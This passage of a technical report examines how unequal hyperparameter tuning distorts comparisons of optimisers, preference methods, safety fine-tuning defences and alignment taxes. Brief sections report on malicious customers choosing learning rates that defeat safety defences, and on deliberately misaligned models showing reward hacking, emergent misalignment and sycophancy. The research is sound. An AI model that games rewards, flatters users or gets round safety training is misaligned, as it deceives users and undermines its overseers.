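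After this tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast. Better tuning of the baseline explains the drop from the claimed speedups of 2 times to at most 1.4, and the further drop to 1.1 came with the larger models. At the largest size, Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from a formula fitted to the smaller models. They checked those predictions against a full search only for AdamW, so a rival's true advantage could be slightly different. The remaining speedup made no visible difference to ability. After training on 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.2% on ten tests with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, one of the fastest rivals.

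The study also shows why it is unfair to give every method the same settings instead of tuning each one. The best weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using 0.1 for both would have handicapped Lion. Another optimiser, Soap, lost its lead over a rival when its learning rate was doubled from the best value.

The loss curves of different optimisers also sometimes crossed as the learning rate decayed, so an optimiser that led at an intermediate checkpoint could finish behind another.

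Even careful tuning doesn't settle a ranking for all conditions. Another large study of the same question ranked two optimisers above Muon that Wen and colleagues would have expected to rank below it. They attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, and also point to differences in how widely each team searched for learning rates. There seems to be no similar study of alignment taxes. The optimiser results show that uneven tuning can create an effect as large as the one a paper reports, but not how often this has happened in alignment research.

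### Twenty preference methods with shared settings

Li compared DPO with 19 variants of it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training each with five seeds and testing it on GSM8K. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO was significantly worse, scoring 38.2% to DPO's 49.8%. But in a smaller comparison at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO's 83.9%.

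SimPO drops DPO's frozen reference copy and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(β × gap − γ),

where the gap is the better response's average minus the worse one's, and γ is a margin that the model should aim to exceed. Li used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1 for SimPO, as for DPO and the other main preference methods, and set γ to 0.5. Li describes these as each method's published defaults, chosen to reflect what practitioners do and to avoid a separate search for every variant. For SimPO, the published values are very different:

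| Source | β | γ | Gap needed to reach the margin (γ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO* | 2.0–2.5 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.12–0.8 |
| *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) | 1.0–1.5 | about 1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| *Dr. SoW* (2024) | 10–18 | 3.0–5.4 | 0.3 |
| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

A gap of 0.8 means the tokens of the better response are typically about 2.2 times as probable as those of the worse one. A gap of 5 means they are about 150 times as probable, a ratio few pairs of sensible responses could reach.

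The effect on training shows up in the weight that SimPO gives each pair, σ(γ − β × gap). With settings from the original paper, the model learns mostly from pairs that it still ranks wrongly. With Li's settings, it learns almost equally from all of them:

| Weight on a pair | Gap −1 (ranked wrongly) | Gap 0 | Gap +1 (ranked correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2.0, γ = 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
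| β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

*ξ-DPO* (2026) says SimPO is hard to tune partly because β not only scales the updates but also controls how much training down-weights pairs that the model already separates well.

The same β has a different effect in DPO, which sums log-probabilities over the whole response instead of averaging them. For 100-token responses, a β of 0.1 multiplies the average per-token difference by 10 in DPO but by 0.1 in SimPO. Setting β to 0.1 for both therefore doesn't treat them equally, because DPO scales the difference about a hundred times more. That value also suits DPO, for which the SimPO paper searched values from 0.01 to 0.1.

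The unusual β is therefore a plausible cause of SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody has confirmed this. Li's 7-billion-parameter SimPO run used the same β and did well, so the setting doesn't always lead to poor results. A few runs at 1.5 billion parameters with a β of 2 would do much to settle the question.

SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is uncertain. Its lead over DPO is 26 questions out of 1,319, or about 1.4 standard errors. Its nine-point lead over SFT depends on formatting. Li's main measure counts only answers in the exact expected format, and under a more lenient measure SimPO scores about 81% and SFT about 80%. The shared learning rate may also have hurt SFT. Meng, Xia and Chen used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training and at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ for preference optimisation. Li used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both, and SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy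 by only 0.6 points.

### What the missing winners mean

The finding that no variant significantly beat DPO is weaker than it sounds. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With five seeds and the correction for 19 comparisons, a variant with a similar spread would have needed a lead of about six points to be significant. A bug in the handling of seeds also makes the spreads uncertain. Li states that the design could detect one-point differences, but this arithmetic does not support that.

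ORPO had the largest lead, 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 failed the corrected test. If all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO and had DPO's spread, each five-seed average would have a standard error of about one point, and the best of the 19 would score about 1.9 points too high by chance. That is less than half of ORPO's lead, so ORPO may be somewhat better than DPO on this task.

More thorough tuning supports Li's general conclusion, though not the result for SimPO. Meng, Xia and Chen searched the learning rate and method-specific hyperparameters separately for each preference method, and warned that earlier work may have used badly tuned baselines. They too found that many variants had no advantage over DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, judges preferred DPO's answers to a reference model's 18.2% of the time, after an adjustment for length, compared with 14.4%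 for IPO, 14.2% for KTO, 12.2% for ORPO and 22.0% for SimPO.

Their own search budgets were unequal. If they tried every combination they list, SimPO had 48 configurations and DPO had 12. Assuming normally distributed scores, the best of 48 should beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points across four settings, so the larger search could explain even the smallest lead only if the standard deviation across configurations were more than six points. SimPO also beat R-DPO, a DPO variant that also had 48 configurations, by 3.6 to 4.8 points. The number of configurations therefore probably explains little of SimPO's advantage. The effect of choosing good ranges is harder to estimate. The search covered only two values of β for SimPO, 2.0 and 2.5, which suggests that the range had already been narrowed in earlier experiments.

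### Safety defences and the learning rate

Sensitivity to settings is a particular problem for defences that try to keep a model safe while a customer fine-tunes it. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and BEA trains the model to associate a hidden trigger with safe behaviour. The paper's own method, also called AsFT, treats the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned base as a safe direction and penalises updates in other directions.

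In the main experiments, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the remaining examples were news articles to classify, the results were:

| Defence | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 17.6% | 84.3% |
| SafeInstr | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| BEA | 16.4% | 84.4% |
| AsFT | 4.0% | 84.3% |

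Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate. SafeInstr and BEA kept unsafe answers rare only within a narrow range and failed quickly outside it, while AsFT worked over a wider range. At the learning rate used for the table above, the two older defences barely improved on having no defence. Comparing each defence at its best learning rate might show a much smaller gap between them and AsFT, though the order might stay the same.

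Tuning the learning rate for each defence would not clearly be fairer, however. A company that offers fine-tuning may let customers choose the learning rate, and a malicious customer can choose one at which the defence fails. A defence is therefore more useful if it works across a wide range of rates, much as Sivaprasad and colleagues argue for optimisers. The relevant result is the average or worst score across the rates customers could use, and the best score matters little. Each score should be reported with the task accuracy at the same rate, because the model may have stayed safe only by learning little.

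AsFT has its own setting, the strength of the penalty. The main experiments used 1, but AsFT worked well for values between 0.1 and 10, and accuracy fell only above 10. Because it worked across this hundredfold range, its result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of penalty strength.

### Four ways to divide the search

| Rule | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | Which method does better after the same number of tries? | The same number of trials covers a large search space more thinly than a small one |
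| Equal search compute | Which gives a better model for the same spending on search? | Earlier experiments that narrowed the ranges go uncounted |
| Published defaults | What does a user get without tuning? | The defaults may suit a different model, dataset or version of the loss |
| Tuning only the baseline | Does the new method win against a better-tuned rival? | If the new method loses, the cause may be its lack of tuning |

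Methods given the same number of trials can use considerably different amounts of compute. By the earlier estimates, a DPO run takes 16NL operations per preference pair, while SimPO takes 12NL because it has no reference copy. The compute for 12 DPO runs is therefore enough for 16 SimPO runs, or 32 SFT runs on the same number of examples. Sivaprasad and colleagues counted trials because their calculation needed independent draws, but their conclusions also held when they counted time.

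For a developer choosing between methods, equal search compute is usually the most relevant rule, since it penalizes methods that need more compute per run or more trials to find good settings. It doesn't account for prior experience with a method, however. Dodge and colleagues point out that well-known methods have better search ranges because many people have already used them, and that there may be no simple way to make such comparisons fair. A new alignment method can instead have the advantage if its inventors spent months tuning it and only a few hours tuning the baseline.

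Published defaults work best when the new experiment resembles the one they came from. Copying a value without checking how the loss uses it can defeat the purpose of using published defaults, as with a β of 0.1 for SimPO.

Tuning only the baseline is a low-compute way to test a claim that a new method is better, because it biases the comparison against the claim. The same bias makes it a poor way to show that two methods are equal, or that an alignment intervention has a large tax. If a team searches 21 configurations of the benign control and runs the aligned model once, part of the measured tax will come from the unequal search.

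Under any of these rules, the best configuration should lie inside the range searched. If it is at the edge, as ORPO's was in the experiment by Lahlou and colleagues, the search has not shown how well the method can do. The next trials should extend the range in that direction.

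## Choosing a model by target score or by what it retains

A team can give two alignment methods equal search budgets and still misstate their taxes, because it then has to choose one configuration of each to report. In this invented example, the team tries two learning rates for each of two safety methods:

| Configuration | Gain in safety score | Change in mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Method J, low learning rate | +29 | −2 |
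| Method J, high learning rate | +30 | −12 |
| Method K, low learning rate | +27 | −2 |
| Method K, high learning rate | +29 | −3 |

If the team reports the safest configuration of each method, J has a tax of 12 points and K a tax of 3. But J's other configuration is one point less safe and loses only two points in mathematics. Most of J's reported tax therefore comes from the team's rule of selecting the safest configuration.

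### Selection rules and frontiers

Let G be the gain, meaning the trained model's score on the new task minus the original model's. Let R be the change in the average score on tests of earlier capabilities. R is negative if the model has forgotten something, and −R is the loss. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, set out two rules that take both into account:

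- Choose the configuration with the highest G + R.
- Choose the configuration with the highest G among those with −R ≤ ε, where ε is the largest acceptable loss.

In an alignment experiment, the new task is safe behaviour, and −R is the alignment tax measured by comparing the model before and after alignment, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026).

The sum contains an implicit value judgement. If R averages nine tests, a one-point gain on the new task cancels out a nine-point loss on one of them. Averaging also lets improvements on some tests hide losses on others. *TMS* (2026) avoids this with a forgetting score that counts only the tests on which the model got worse. The second rule makes the acceptable loss explicit, but a small change in ε can change which method wins.

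Some teams choose a checkpoint by a training signal instead. In DPO, this can be the margin by which the model prefers better responses to worse ones. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of 7-billion-parameter models, reports that a larger margin can accompany lower capability, so choosing the checkpoint with the largest margin may select a less capable model.

Researchers can also plot every configuration's gain against its retention instead of choosing a single configuration. A configuration is on the frontier if no other configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A method whose frontier is higher everywhere is better however one weighs gain against retention. The frontier can include only configurations that somebody ran, so a poor search can still make a method look worse than it is.

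### The case that on-policy training forgets less

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just produced, as in most RL, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere, as in ordinary SFT. Several papers have argued that on-policy training causes less forgetting. If so, alignment methods based on RL should degrade the model's existing capabilities less than those based on SFT.

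In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared SFT with GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. They measured retention with six tests, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, retention stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same difference.

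Shenfeld and colleagues compared frontiers, so the choice of a single winner can't explain this result. For SFT, they varied the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, along with the schedule, batch size and number of epochs. If they ran every combination listed, SFT had 80 configurations and GRPO had 10, so SFT lost despite the larger search. Compute was far from equal, though, because GRPO sampled 64 responses to each prompt. By the earlier formulas, that takes about 85 times as much compute as one SFT pass over a response of the same length.

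To find out which part of RL mattered, they trained with four objectives on the chemistry questions. A simple on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, an offline method that also learns from wrong responses, behaved much like SFT. Training on the model's own current responses therefore mattered more than learning from wrong ones.

An example shows why this might keep a model close to its starting point. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, and wrong answers the other 40% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers and rescaling gives probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution containing only correct answers is closer to the original. If a human annotator always writes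 the third answer, SFT pushes the model towards a distribution with a divergence of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, although both distributions give only correct answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen models. They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then measured the average loss on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. These are the results for their two larger models, with negative losses meaning improvement:

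| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

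Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. SFT on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it to little or none. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT on self-generated answers, forgetting decreased, but the model didn't reach the same target score even after ten epochs. They do not mention changing the batch size in this test, although batch size matters.

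On-policy data alone may not prevent severe forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that RL avoided it in robot-control models only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

*RL's Razor* also claims that, regardless of training method, a model forgets more the further it moves from the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. If this holds, researchers could estimate forgetting without testing every earlier skill.

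The strongest evidence comes from a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many output distributions were equally accurate. Across RL and SFT runs, a quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%.

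They also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to the original and trained it on those labels with SFT. This network forgot less than the RL networks, so SFT can retain more than RL if its training data is close enough to what the model already does.

In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variance. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27), but they pooled three tasks with very different scales. The divergences for SFT were around 800 to 1,250 on Countdown and at most 61 on the other two tasks. The correlation within each task, calculated from the published results, is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.9 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each task has only six points.

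Most of that correlation comes from the gap between GRPO, which has low divergence and little forgetting, and the two forms of SFT. KL divergence is a poor predictor of which form of SFT leads to more forgetting. In four of the six pairs, the form with the larger divergence had less forgetting.

Other results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting rose with KL divergence on one dataset but often fell with it on another, again with six points per comparison. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) reported that an RL-trained model retained more than an SFT model despite a larger divergence. They measured divergence on the retention tasks instead of the new task, and their RL run started from the SFT model, so the result doesn't directly test the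 claim in *RL's Razor*. KL divergence seems useful as a rough warning of forgetting, but it can't replace capability tests.

### Retuning supervised fine-tuning

Joshi and colleagues (November 2026) argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from its hyperparameters. They reran experiments from two earlier papers, *Retaining by Doing* and a 2026 paper on self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and looked for SFT configurations with a similar gain on the target task but less forgetting.

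SDFT is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that also sees a correct demonstration. It needs no reward. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use for two epochs with both methods:

| Configuration | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Earlier capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 |
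| SFT, highest tool-use score | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT, gentler settings | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |

The gentler SFT configuration scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier capability. Choosing by the target score alone would therefore select the configuration that kept less of the earlier capability.

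The retests of *Retaining by Doing* gave even larger differences. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, then the change in earlier capabilities:

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
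| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU, the gentler settings improved both target score and retention, so the original SFT runs were badly tuned even judged by target score alone. On IFEval, the gentler settings produced a smaller gain but much better retention. GRPO still beat the retuned SFT on both measures for the smaller model on MMLU. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO with only one recipe per setting, so tuning it too might have improved its results.

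The original settings are uncertain. Chen and colleagues state a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 8-billion-parameter model, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the training script that came with the paper. The published losses fit the higher rate better. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 32, the retuned IFEval run lost only 1.6 points.

On MMLU with the larger model, the gentler run used a fifth of the learning rate but took eight times as many steps because its batches were smaller. If the schedules had the same shape, it had 1.6 times as much H, the sum of learning rates that this report used earlier as a rough measure of training dose. The gentler runs therefore did not succeed simply by training less. Many small updates taught the task as well as fewer large ones and did far less damage. Chen and colleagues' low-rate runs may have fallen short on the target task because their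 dose was too small. If their batch size stayed fixed, those runs had only a tenth of the original dose after two epochs and half of it after ten.

According to Joshi and colleagues, fewer epochs would not have prevented the forgetting because it began early in training. A third epoch at a low learning rate increased the gain slightly but did not match the best two-epoch runs at higher rates.

A lower learning rate can do more damage than a higher one. In the one-epoch runs by Ren and colleagues, the lower rate damaged instruction following more and cut the MMLU-Pro score by 3.2 points, while the higher rate raised that score. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) finds that the learning rate's effect on forgetting varies with the model and the new task, and warns against assuming that one rate is safe for every model and task.

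### SFT and self-distillation under the same rules

Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT and SDFT on three new tasks: chemistry, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. They measured retention on nine kinds of test, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes for each method. They also tried two values for SDFT's additional setting, so SDFT had twice as many configurations.

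| New task and method | Gain, highest G + R | Loss, highest G + R | Best gain, loss at most 2 | Best gain, loss at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Law, SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Law, SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

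Under the joint rule, SDFT's sum was only 0.6 points higher than the other method's on both chemistry and tool use. On law, SDFT gained more and lost less, which put its sum eight points ahead. Its larger search may have contributed to that lead, but probably explains little of it. Results with a 14-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern.

The law results also show how much the choice of limit can matter. With an allowed loss of two points, SDFT's advantage in gain was 1.3 points, and with an allowed loss of three it was 11.2. A paper that reported results at only one limit could make the methods look almost equal or very different.

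Choosing a model by its new-task score alone hurt both methods. On chemistry, it added 2.2 points to SFT's gain on the new task but 7.1 points to its loss on earlier abilities. On law, it added 0.1 points to SDFT's gain and 3.1 points to its loss. Retention therefore still needed checking with on-policy training, although SDFT kept its losses mild over a wider range of learning rates.

Two of the three new tasks have weak tests. Joshi and colleagues chose the tool-use configurations on the same 97 questions they used for the final scores, because the set was too small to split. Many of the law questions are reworded from questions in the training data, so the law scores partly reflect recall.

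Testing retention for every configuration takes a lot of compute, so they also looked for a search that tests fewer configurations. It starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate. If the loss exceeds two points, the search moves to lower rates, and otherwise to higher ones, halving the remaining range each time. It then tries the next larger batch size at the best rate found, and stops if that doesn't help. When they applied this search to the completed SFT runs, it needed 4 configurations instead of 21. It found the best configuration for chemistry and tool use, but for law it found one whose sum was 2.7 points below the best.

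Joshi and colleagues chose the same configurations using only MMLU, a mathematics test and a refusal test as they did using all nine tests. They picked these three tests using the chemistry results, then confirmed them on the other two tasks. They found no warning sign in the training loss or in how far the weights had moved, so some retention testing was still necessary.

### Generative and multiple-choice tests

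The size of a measured loss depends heavily on the type of test. In a generative test, the model writes a program, solution or answer. In many multiple-choice tests, the researcher only compares the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed options. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' models lost about 20 to 49 points on the generative tests and only 3 to 8 on the others.

The tool-use runs show the same split. With the settings that gave the highest tool-use score, SFT lowered the instruction-following score from 73.3 to 40.1, but MMLU only from 71.8 to 70.5. On average, the two generative tests fell by 25 points and the four multiple-choice tests by less than four. The overall loss was 10.7 points, but it would have been much larger if the average had included more generative tests. Losses are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different tests.

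One explanation is that the model still has the knowledge but has become worse at producing a usable answer. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), models trained further on specialised text seemed to forget a great deal when tested with chat-style prompts, partly because they wrote code in which the answer was hard to find. The same kind of models forgot much less when the prompts included worked examples. Unusable answers are still a problem for users, but a little further training may fix them more easily than it restores lost knowledge.

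The average can also hide large changes within one type of test. After SFT on chemistry under the joint rule, instruction following fell by 9.0 points and programming rose by 5.8, but the average loss was only 1.4. If we count only the falls, as *TMS* does, and average over all nine tests, the loss is 2.2 for SFT and 3.6 for SDFT.

### What remains of the dispute

Joshi and colleagues closed most of the gap in forgetting between SFT and on-policy training, in the settings they retested, by changing only the learning rate and batch size. Their results contradict the strong claim that SFT inevitably forgets far more. Evidence still supports the weaker claim that on-policy training often gives a better trade-off, especially where a large gain is hard to reach with gentle hyperparameters. After they retuned SFT, SDFT still led on law and GRPO still led with the smallest model on MMLU.

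The retests also don't fully explain the frontiers in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues reported that SFT on chemistry caused substantial forgetting at high accuracy in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues trained the two larger models on questions from the same collection, using a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 16 and two epochs, and the models lost less than 1.5 points. *RL's Razor* lists those values in its sweep, so poor hyperparameters are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training responses and retention tests differed between the two studies, and either difference could have contributed. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in the SDFT paper and do not know why.

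Joshi and colleagues' results are compatible with KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Gentler SFT may cause less forgetting because it keeps the model closer to the original, as *RL's Razor* would predict. They did not track KL divergence, so this remains untested, but measuring it on their existing runs would be a simple check.

Avoidable forgetting may be common in released models. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested 19 fine-tuned models, 16 of them popular public releases, and found that their scores on general capabilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. The developers may have tuned these models mainly for their target tasks. But the gains on those tasks were also very large, such as a rise from 11.3% to 56.0% on competition mathematics, and nobody has shown that gentler training could produce them.

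A limited search turned up no published reply to Joshi and colleagues.

### From forgetting to alignment taxes

Joshi and colleagues trained models on new tasks in chemistry, tool use and law, and included safety only among the capabilities to retain. Applying their result to alignment taxes is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since safety training can use the same SFT procedure. *Safety Tax*, for example, used a single learning rate, so its large losses may partly reflect that choice. But a model may need larger updates to learn to refuse reliably than to learn chemistry.

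A rule that gives every test equal weight can also select a model with a safety loss that its developer would not accept. In their results, SDFT on chemistry lowered the jailbreak-resistance score from 21.5 to 13.4 and the refusal score from 77.2 to 73.0, while the nine-test average fell by only 3.2 points.

No one seems to have compared major alignment methods after tuning each one for both safety and retention. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots frontiers for SFT and DPO and finds that they offer different trade-offs. However, it measures unwanted change in a model's other values rather than loss of capability, and it plots six checkpoints from each training run instead of separately tuned models.

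*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result on capabilities. It compares ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safe responses the model wrote beforehand, with an on-policy method. There, the model writes new responses during training, and a frozen copy given an extra safety instruction scores each token. Both methods used the same source of prompts, three epochs, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

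| Model | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, on-policy | On-policy lead in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 0.3 |
| R1-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 8.9 |
| R1-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 2.3 |

Reasoning scores fell by an average of 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with the on-policy method. The on-policy models were also safer in all five cases, so these models would rank above the ThinkSafe ones however safety was weighed against reasoning. More than half of their average lead in reasoning came from one programming test, HumanEval.

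Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, but they did not tune the learning rate or batch size for either method. They also chose the on-policy teacher's safety instruction from 30 candidates, which gave that method an extra search. A smaller batch or a different learning rate might give ThinkSafe the same safety with less loss of capability, as gentler settings did for SFT on chemistry and tool use. It might also make ThinkSafe less safe. Only a sweep that measures both safety and capability would show which happens.

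## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

No experiment can match steps, tokens, examples, epochs, compute and search all at once, so the design has to start from the question.

### Questions and controls

| Question | Hold equal | Leave free | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the alignment content itself make the model less capable? | Steps, batch size, learning-rate schedule, unique examples and epochs, for the aligned arms and a benign control | Tokens and FLOPs, if response lengths differ | The control data may teach or erode the tested skill, and the shared settings may suit one arm better |
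| Which method gives a developer the best model? | Total cost of data, search, training and testing, with every method tuned under the same selection rule | Steps, examples, epochs and number of configurations | Earlier experience may have narrowed one method's search, and FLOPs leave out engineers' time |
| Which method makes the best use of scarce labels? | Number of labels, including labels for tuning | Rollouts and compute | The winner may have used more compute, and the ranking may change with the number of labels |

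The usual before-and-after tax, defined in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, suits the developer's question, but a developer may care about more than compute and test scores. Tice and colleagues include the difficulty of implementing a method in its safety tax, and note that adding documents to an existing training mix requires no new algorithm.

Once the question is clear, the rest of the design can follow in this order:

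1. Set the level of safety that every method must reach, so that no method looks harmless because it did very little.
2. Choose the capability tests, the controls and the selection rule.
3. Train one arm with a few seeds to estimate the natural variation, and use that to decide how many seeds the study needs.
4. Write down what result would count as a difference, then run the study.
5. Retrain the chosen configurations with new seeds and test them on new questions.

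A control doesn't have to use benign data. If a method changes two things at once, researchers can train an arm that changes only one of them. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, did this for a method that restricts safety training to a quarter of a model's attention heads, the small units that relate tokens to one another. The method picks the heads where safety and general ability seem to conflict least. As a control, they trained a random quarter of the heads with the same data, recipe and number of steps. The table shows how many points each model lost on average over four tests of knowledge and reasoning:

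| Model | All heads trained | Random quarter | Low-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Without the control, choosing the right heads would appear to prevent a loss of 24.6 points for Llama. Training a random quarter of the heads prevented 21.0 points of that loss, so the choice of heads accounts for only 3.5. The Llama model with random heads was also slightly safer than the fully trained one, so weaker safety training doesn't explain its smaller loss. It might partly explain the smaller losses for Qwen and Mistral, whose models with fewer trained heads ended up less safe.

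Consistency training teaches a model to answer similarly across different samples or wordings of a prompt, often by fine-tuning it on answers selected from its own samples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to models they had deliberately misaligned. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had written to each prompt, with no selection. This separates the effect of selecting answers from the effect of training on the model's own answers.

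The control reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as consistency training did. Selection was therefore not necessary for an improvement. However, the share of runs that improved does not measure the size of the improvement. The control reduced emergent misalignment by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.3 for one of the consistency methods. Sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answers) fell by 0.7 points with the control but rose by 4.2 and 7.8 points with two of the selection and revision methods.

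### A worked study

Everything in this example is invented. A team has a model with 5 billion parameters that scores 70.0 in mathematics and fulfils 40% of harmful requests. It wants to compare two ways of making the model safer, both by SFT on the same 3,200 harmful prompts:

- Public answers: the team downloads safe answers that a larger model wrote.
- Self-written answers: the team's own model writes 15 answers to each prompt, a safety classifier of the same size scores them, and the team keeps one safe answer.

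The benign control trains on 3,200 harmless prompts about history and travel, with answers from the same larger model. In all three datasets, prompts average 100 tokens and responses 400. Each run lasts two epochs, so it processes 0.64 million prompt tokens and 2.56 million response tokens.

At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model takes 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Testing it takes another 2.4 × 10¹⁶, for a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁷. To make the self-written data, 48,000 rollouts must be generated and then scored, with 24 million tokens processed in each step. This takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, as much as training and testing four models.

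The team compares the methods under two rules. Under equal updates, every method takes 200 steps with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under equal compute, each method gets 14.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in total, and the team tunes the learning rate and batch size. It keeps the configuration with the best mathematics score on validation questions, considering only configurations that fulfil at most 6% of harmful requests.

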